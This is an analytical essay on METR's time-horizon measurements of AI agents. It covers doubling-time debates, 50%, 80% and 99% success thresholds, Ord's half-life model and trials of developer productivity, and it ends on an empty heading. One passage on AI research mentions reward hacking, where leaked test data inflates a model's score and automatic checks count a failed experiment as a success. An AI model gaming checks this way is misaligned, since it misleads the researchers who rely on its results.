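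If the faster growth were temporary, models would still keep the gains. Doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years would add about 3.4 doublings, making horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. But anyone who extended the faster trend beyond that period would predict that models reach longer horizons too early.

#### The early part of a faster-than-exponential curve

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each took 10% less, the doubling time would fall by about half after seven doublings. If the first doubling took seven months, any number of doublings would fit within 70 months, so the horizon would grow without limit in that time.

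METR compared how well a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, fit the models it had measured from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fit best by a wide margin. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth, but it provides little evidence about milder forms of acceleration. METR also made the comparison before it had measured most of the models whose results suggest a speed-up.

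The early data are also too imprecise to show whether growth has sped up. Kwa's two possible values for GPT-2's horizon, half a second and three seconds, barely change the long-run trend, but they give different doubling times for the early period. With half a second, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about five months on the TH1 tasks, and with three seconds it was about seven. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, it was about four and a half months. So the change between the two periods could be quite small or large, depending on the horizon assumed for GPT-2, which could barely do any of the tasks.

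#### What would settle it

The explanations imply different doubling times for 2027. If the change around 2024 was lasting, the doubling time should stay at three or four months. If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, the doubling time should rise back toward seven months. If growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time should fall below three months and keep falling. Developers could also help test these explanations by publishing what share of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning, because that would show whether the share still has room to grow.

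To tell these apart, METR needs to measure human times on many more long tasks and run both older and newer models on the same tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 768 hours two years later, which is more than four months of full-time work. Timing several people on tasks of that length would be slow and expensive, and a model released in the meantime could already have a time horizon longer than those tasks.

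Later models provide one rough test of the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra describes her forecast of the horizon at the end of 2026, which she made when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because she wasn't sure whether growth had sped up. METR then estimated 12 hours for a model released in February and at least 16 for one it added to its chart in May. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are well above the seven-month trend, which would have reached about 6 or 7 hours in February and 9 in May.

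### Other measures of AI progress

The best check on whether the speed-up came only from METR's tasks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different benchmarks. The ECI also began to rise about twice as fast as before in early 2024. This is fairly strong evidence that something changed then, although coding and math benchmarks may benefit from the same training methods.

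Since then the ECI has grown steadily. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting these points into horizons. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. The conversion relies on METR's measurements, so it can't confirm the horizons. But the index's steady rise looks more like a lasting change of slope than a curve that keeps getting steeper, and as of late 2026 there is no sign of the slowdown that would follow a temporary boost.

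METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, as measured by the company's own version of the index, the AECI. TheZvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make this much less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

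There are good reasons not to apply this result to the whole industry. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier. The difference between Epoch's 14 points and OpenAI's 16.4 is much smaller than the near doubling at Anthropic, and may reflect only the different index versions and periods.

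Time horizons from other benchmarks also grow exponentially, but at different rates. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They think this is too short because the people who labeled the tasks underestimated how long the easiest ones would take. Those underestimates make weak models' horizons too short, which exaggerates the growth from weak models to strong ones.

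Estimates based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, gave a doubling time of about five months in early 2026, with horizons almost four times as long as METR's. The benchmarks show rapid exponential growth since 2023, but they differ on the rate and even more on the horizon of any particular model.

### Whether the exponential comes from the scale

The ECI rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, although both describe many of the same models. This suggests an objection to METR's chart, which is that the exponential growth may come from how METR spaced its tasks. The tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. A model that passed 6 percentage points more of the tasks than its predecessor would then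 have about twice the horizon, so modest, steady gains on the benchmark would look like exponential growth.

The arithmetic is correct, but the spacing doesn't cause the growth. The length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% doesn't depend on how many tasks of each length are in the set. If METR added a hundred more one-hour tasks of typical difficulty, every model's overall score would change, but an agent that passes half of all two-hour tasks would still have a horizon of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the calculation doesn't force them to grow exponentially. If each new model had added only ten minutes to the horizon, the line on METR's chart would flatten out.

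The objection is right, though, that exponential growth in the horizon does not mean that ability itself grows exponentially. Ability has no natural unit, and doublings of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Human time is still a useful unit for measuring how much work an agent can take over, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI research itself has become more productive.

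### What slower growth in computing power would do

The growth in time horizons since 2019 depended on developers using more and more computing power. Parker Whitfill and colleagues found that computing power had grown three- to fourfold each year, and that time horizons had grown at about the same rate. If the two are closely linked, horizons will grow more slowly once companies can no longer afford to add computing power so quickly.

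For example, suppose growth in computing power falls from 3.5 times a year to 1.9 times. That halves the number of doublings per year. If the horizon's growth slows in proportion, its doubling time goes from under 7 months to about 13. Such a slowdown is likely at some point, since continuing at the historical rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

The weakness of this argument is that several things grew steadily over the same years, including knowledge of how to train models, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the trend each one caused. Researchers also use computing power to run experiments, so a shortage could slow the discovery of better methods too. Its effect on the horizon would then be larger than the effect of smaller training runs alone.

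Recent years suggest that growth in time horizons is less closely tied to growth in computing power than it appears. From 2024 to 2025, horizons grew by a factor of ten or more a year, much faster than computing power. Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These inputs include more than computing power, so both findings could be partly right.

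METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that computing power, data or a lack of new methods would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

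## What success rate the forecasts should use

Most of the doubling times above are for the 50% horizon. An agent that fails half the time on tasks of that length may not be able to take over AI research. If the work needs a higher success rate, the usable horizon is shorter and the forecast date is later. METR's data show roughly how much shorter the horizon is at 80%, but almost nothing about 99%.

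### Why METR uses 50%

METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. Tasks near that length produce a mix of passes and failures, and the fitted curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate causes only a small error in the horizon. On the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6, lowering the required success rate from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon by about 7%, while lowering it from 99% to 98% more than triples the horizon.

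METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by Kwa, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than TH1.1 has in total. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of passing them all.

Faulty tasks also make it hard to measure time horizons at high success rates. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

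### The 80% horizon

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa calls "kind of an afterthought". They come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons, so they are not a separate measurement. If a new agent improves only on the hardest tasks, its curve becomes flatter and its 80% horizon can fall.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but grew at nearly the same rate. In the first version of their paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. In a later version, which includes o3, the doubling times are 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon.

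The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looks wider for newer models. The figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. If the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, the gap is about tenfold. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would then have doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon about every five months.

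But the way METR fits the curve may explain much of this gap. Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve because it occasionally fails very easy tasks. When the METR researcher left out those failures, its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours and its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, so the gap shrank to about fourfold. The easy failures are real, and they matter to anyone who needs 99% success, but they are weak evidence about the task length at which success drops to 80%. Errors in the human completion times also tend to lower the 80% horizon. The researcher's rough correction raises it by about 20%, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

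The change of task set probably contributed too. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The slopes imply a gap of less than fourfold for 15 of 32 models on TH1, but for only 1 of 20 on TH1.1. Jonas Moss (2026) found in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

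A METR researcher, and later Nguyen and Fithian, predicted held-out results better by giving every model the same slope, which makes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons the same for every model. This suggests that much of the variation in this ratio between models is noise, though it doesn't prove that the ratio is constant. The evidence that 80% horizons have grown more slowly since early 2025 is therefore weak.

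### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple rule for converting a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive material:

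P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

As before, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which is now also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and about 6% of 48-hour tasks.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

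The 80% horizon is 0.32*h*, or about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

Ord explains this by assuming that a long task consists of many steps and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. His model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same rate in the 2025 study, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. It fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15.

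It is much less accurate for Opus 4.6. From a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, more than three times METR's estimate.

### How little is known about 99%

The two curves differ far more at high success rates. In the half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about 10 minutes at 99% success (720 minutes divided by 69).

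On a logistic curve, the number of halvings from the 50% horizon to the horizon at a higher success rate is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, and ln(99) is 3.3 times ln(4). The 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, a difference of 3.36 halvings. The 99% horizon is therefore 3.36 × 3.3, or about 11.1, halvings below 12 hours, which is about 20 seconds.

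| Success rate | Half-life model: fraction of the 50% horizon | Halvings | Logistic curve for Opus 4.6: fraction of the 50% horizon | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 1/10 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 1/40 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1/70 | 6.1 | 1/2,300 | 11.1 |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 9.4 | 1/110,000 | 16.7 |

The same agent could therefore have a 99% horizon of 10 minutes or 20 seconds. The 20-second figure, which comes from the logistic curve, is also very sensitive to the 80% horizon used to calculate it. It falls to 11 seconds if the 80% horizon is 60 minutes instead of 70, and rises to 30 seconds if it is 80 minutes. The test without easy failures gave a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours, which put the logistic figure at about 4 minutes. None of these figures comes from measuring how often the agent fails at tasks of that length.

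### Whether the failure rate is really constant

In January 2026, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant when this parameter is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when it is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Taken literally, these values mean that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and that this effect is stronger for people.

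Ord accepted the result two weeks later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He concluded that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, so the 99% horizon is probably shorter than 1/70 of the 50% horizon. But the Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic one, and Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is 20 times shorter still. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

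The falling failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It then succeeds at 73% of all one-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, 73% success at one hour would imply 0.6% at 16 hours. Instead, it succeeds at 25% of 16-hour tasks, because it still passes half of the easier ones. Its failure rate therefore appears to fall, although the rate is constant on every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

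Zhao proved that METR's curve can't distinguish the two explanations, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant throughout each task, the chance of passing a one-hour task twice equals the chance of passing a comparable two-hour task once. Passing the one-hour task twice is less likely than passing the two-hour task once if the failure rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

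Zhao found no model in METR's data whose failure rate clearly falls. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models on TH1 and for most leading models on TH1.1. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with measured human times, the results no longer pointed to a rising rate for any of the leading models. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also mean just that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. The work is a preprint by one author, who used AI for much of the mathematics and code.

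This dispute matters for understanding why agents fail, but resolving it wouldn't make the half-life model a good way to predict 99% horizons. Someone who gives an agent a new task usually doesn't know whether it is one of the easy ones, so the relevant success rate is the average over all tasks. That average doesn't follow Ord's curve, whether or not success on each individual task does.

### Whether 50% says anything about dependable work

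Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of whether anyone could depend on an agent. METR partly agrees. Kwa writes that some tasks aren't worth automating until agents succeed at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences and are hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also lists reliability among the reasons that people still do many tasks themselves, even tasks much shorter than the measured horizons.

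#### A higher threshold may only delay the date

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. If the horizon at a higher success rate is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated delays of roughly one year for 80%, two for 90%, four for 99% and six for 99.9%.

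Estimates of the delay between AI agents completing tasks of a given length 50% of the time and 99% of the time differ by years, which matters for forecasting when AI research will be automated. In the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, it is 11.1 doublings behind, a delay of almost four years at that rate, or six and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months.

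The 99% horizon might not be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. An agent that randomly fails 2% of tasks, however short, has no 99% horizon, even if its 50% horizon keeps doubling for years. METR's researcher mentions evidence that people fail about 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, so a small minimum failure rate would not be unique to AI.

#### People fail too

Requiring a 50% success rate is less lenient than it sounds if the people an agent would replace also fail half the time, as people did on the longer tasks in the 2025 study. But many of those failures were unrelated to the task, so the study may be a poor guide to how well people perform at work.

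*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks it completes at least as reliably as people do. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But small changes in the human results can enormously shift the point where the model and human reliability curves cross. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is more than 800,000 years, but the discussion there also mentions a horizon of only 35.9 minutes with a stronger human baseline. The measure is a reasonable choice of threshold, but METR's data on people are too poor to support it.

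#### Checking and retrying can make up for failures

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful if someone can easily tell which attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, seven attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time.

GPT-5's uneven results near its horizon show that real attempts are far from independent. If GPT-5 passed each task with mixed results half the time, seven attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to only 66%, because it always fails a third of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

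This consistency also makes agents more dependable than a 50% success rate suggests. A company would see far fewer failures if it learned which kinds of task an agent can do and gave it only those. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which agents had a 50% chance of passing a task four times in a row at a task length only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In the half-life model, with tasks of equal difficulty, that length would be four times shorter.

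Retrying also gets expensive on long tasks. *Agent economics*, a forum post that combines Ord's model with the cost of running agents, points out that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labor grows only linearly. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent in the half-life model would need about 1,000 attempts per success. The logistic curve for Opus 4.6 implies only about five, but that is an extrapolation to a 120-hour task, which is longer than any METR has.

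Checking the work along the way helps a great deal. In the half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 94% chance of completing each hour of a 12-hour task. If someone checks every hour's work and has the agent redo any hour that failed, the task takes about 12.7 hours on average. If they check only the final result, the agent needs two full attempts on average, or 24 hours. This assumes that the agent can fix a failed step by trying again, which the evidence on repeated attempts makes doubtful for some steps.

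### What AI research needs

For the work at an AI company that is easy to check, a 50% horizon is a fairly good guide to what agents can take on. When an agent rewrites a program to run faster, another program can compare the outputs and time both versions. Tests can catch many bugs in ordinary code, and a short training run on a small model shows whether a change improved its score. Agents do well on work like this, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly strong at optimization.

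Other experiments can go wrong without anyone noticing, and reward hacking makes this problem worse. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score goes up and the code runs normally, so an automatic check would count the experiment as a success. Researchers then build on the result. If a project depends on 20 findings and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 67%.

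Checks can also be reliable but take too much computing power or time to repeat. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take a training run that occupies many chips for weeks. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. A company therefore can't have an agent choose a method or research direction seven times, test every choice, and keep the best result. These are also the decisions that depend most on research taste.

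Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and they saw agents struggle without clear feedback. People can check the work instead, but their time then limits the pace of the research. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

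The 50% horizon is most useful for predicting when agents can do most of the coding and routine experiments while people review the results. Kokotajlo's 80% threshold is better for predicting an automated coder, which has to replace the whole coding staff. Even 80% is probably too low for AI that runs research without human review, and METR's data can't show how many years later such AI would arrive.

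## Whether results on software tasks carry over to other work

METR's 50% and 80% success rates describe self-contained software problems that a program can score. Much of the work at an AI company and most other office work are different. If agents have shorter horizons on that work but improve at the same rate, forecasts based on METR's trend will be too early by a fixed number of doublings. If agents also improve more slowly on it, the error will grow every year.

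### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks are unlike real ones:

- A program scores every task. The answer has to fit a format the program can read, so the agent rarely has to judge what would be worth making.
- No task involves other people or other agents, so the agent never has to coordinate with a colleague or guess what a competitor will do.
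- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake. One blunder can lose a chess game, but an agent on METR's tasks can usually undo an error and carry on.
- The agent's surroundings stay the same unless the agent changes them, while real projects often change as people work on them.

The tasks also need little context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and most outside experts don't have. For example, someone who maintains a software package can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and knows where to look in the code and whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR removed most of the need for such knowledge so that outsiders could do the tasks.

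Even so, when METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time. A ten-minute task may therefore contain only a few minutes of actual work. This could partly explain why difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

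Lee adds differences that are harder to build into any test. At work, it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change halfway through. When the work is finished, people may disagree about whether it was done well.

Naam argues that this is a selection effect. Benchmark builders need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, so they end up with clear-cut ones, even within computer science. If he is right, more benchmarks of the same kind won't show how agents do on the work they leave out.

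### The 2025 study's own checks

To gauge how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

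The result gives some support for extending the trend, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. The average task had about 3 of the 16 factors, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The study therefore compares very tidy tasks with fairly tidy ones, and the work that matters most for automating research is messier than any task it tested.

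The second check used SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. It gave a doubling time of 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The 70-day figure is probably too short, but there is no sign of slower progress on problems that real programmers had to solve. The check is less informative about the effect of automatic scoring, because the benchmark's creators kept only well-specified problems that a program could check.

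For the third check, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from METR's own code, without requiring that solutions could be scored automatically. The code's maintainers reviewed each solution by hand, as they would a colleague's. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

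One issue was an error message about a missing file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and an outside contractor in 81, and both solutions got full marks. On the same issue, o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 and GPT-4o averaged 0.35, over five attempts each. Another issue, about a flaw in a statistical procedure, took a maintainer 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it and scored only 0.25.

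The agents' results fit the contractors' times, which were 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers'. An agent with a one-hour horizon on METR's scale might therefore handle only tasks that take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Measured by maintainers' times, the horizon would lag by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or roughly 9 to 17 months if it doubles every four months. Five issues are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but it is large enough that it would probably remain in a bigger sample.

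The lag need not be permanent. New employees also start without context, and Kwa and colleagues note that many start doing useful work after about a month. They suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up context the same way and then do the tasks that depend on it. This remains a conjecture, since no agent had a horizon near that length when they wrote.

### Horizons in other fields

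In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several fields. For most benchmarks, only a model's overall score is published, so METR combined the scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people. This method is cruder than the original, and METR warned that the result for any one benchmark is noisy.

| Field | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition math and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
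| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Answering questions about videos | more than half right on videos of about an hour | hard to interpret |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | – | about 20 months |

In other text-based fields, graduate-level science questions and math contests, models' time horizons were about as long as on software tasks and grew about as fast.

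The gap in horizon length was largest for computer use, where an agent looks at the screen and clicks through websites and ordinary programs. A model with a 100-minute horizon on software would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these tasks. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if horizons double every four months. Since horizons grew at similar rates on both kinds of task, computer use is the best example of a field that lags by a roughly constant amount.

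Time horizon is probably the wrong measure for video tasks. A person needs an hour to watch an hour of video, but the answer to a question about it may depend on a single scene. A model can then answer correctly without doing anything like an hour of work.

Driving is the clearest exception to the common growth rate. Its time horizon doubles every 20 months, compared with every four months for software. This is only weak evidence about office work, since self-driving systems aren't language models and have to meet a much higher standard of reliability. But it does show that AI can improve rapidly in one area while improving much more slowly in another.

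All these benchmarks except driving have an answer key or an automatic check. They are good evidence that the trend extends beyond programming to other checkable work, but Naam's objection applies to them all.

### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Programming itself is only partly checkable. A test can show that a change does what it should, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the codebase.

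In August 2025, METR tested how much this matters. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken experienced developers a little over an hour each on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found nothing a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and generally weak code.

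The agent had still done much of the work, even though its success rate fell from 38% to zero. METR estimated that someone would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. The result weakens forecasts that assume nobody needs to look at the agent's code much more than forecasts that assume a developer will finish it.

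In March 2026, METR published a larger test using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

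Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this when it found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The share of changes that maintainers would accept also seemed to rise more slowly from one model to the next than the share that passed the tests, but there was too little data to be sure.

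This is a harsher standard than most programmers face, because they can revise a change after a poor review and resubmit it, while these agents had one attempt and no feedback. Clearer instructions about a project's style may also easily fix some of the complaints. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may write cleaner code. The study is strong evidence that test scores exaggerate how much finished work an agent produces, but weaker evidence that agents can't produce it.

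### Whether AI made experienced developers faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure whether people get more done with AI, instead of scoring agents' work. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

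The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks and still slow these developers down, though many people found this hard to believe. The developers knew their code extremely well and held it to high standards, so the model lacked context that they had, and they had to read and correct what it wrote. Given the gap between contractors and maintainers, we should expect this kind of disappointment. The trial is weak evidence about beginners, new projects or people working in unfamiliar code.

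METR began a second trial later in 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, and reported on it in February 2026. For the 10 developers who had also been in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but the bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. AI would probably have saved a lot of time on those tasks, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early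 2026 than a year before, but that its data were poor evidence of how much, and it set out to redesign the experiment.

The original 19% is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. The finding about perception has held up better, and it matters whenever a company reports how much its staff think AI helps them. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

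### Research on a budget

Few of METR's original tasks required an agent to use its resources carefully, but AI research constantly requires this because experiments cost money. In 2026 METR tried to measure this with an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the money, with the AI cheaper below it and the person cheaper above it.

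METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps. METR used interviews with two of the main contributors and estimates by an AI model to work out that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

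Six AI models then started from an advanced version of the code and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many weren't very original.

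So the best agents were worth using for small, cheap improvements, while a larger budget was better spent on people. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The models also had few easy gains left to find, because volunteers had been optimizing the code for almost two years. Although the totals were low, agents went from contributing nothing to contributing modestly on this open-ended task within about a year, as newer models replaced older ones. But the test still scored results by how long the code took to run, so it doesn't show whether agents can choose a good problem to work on.

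### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update, alongside the longer tasks of TH2. They chose tasks that resemble the parts of AI research that are harder to check.

In one task, a model had to design a new evaluation for AI systems, and METR researchers scored the design. This is close to METR's daily work, so the scorers knew what a good design looks like. They considered none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

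These statements are consistent only if a design can be competent enough to meet the minimum standard without being one that any researcher would want to run. On that reading, the models improved noticeably in a year but had not yet produced anything of value to METR.

In the other task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy and AI research both require telling a good argument from one that only sounds good, without an experiment to settle the matter. A model that can't do this reliably would also have trouble deciding which of its own research ideas deserve computing power.

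Kapoor was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR can run a programming task hundreds of times and let a program score the results, but skilled people have to read every evaluation design, and they may disagree about it. Labels such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" also have no units, so they show the direction of progress but can't be turned into a doubling time, and nobody can yet place these results on METR's chart.

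### A fixed lag or a different trend

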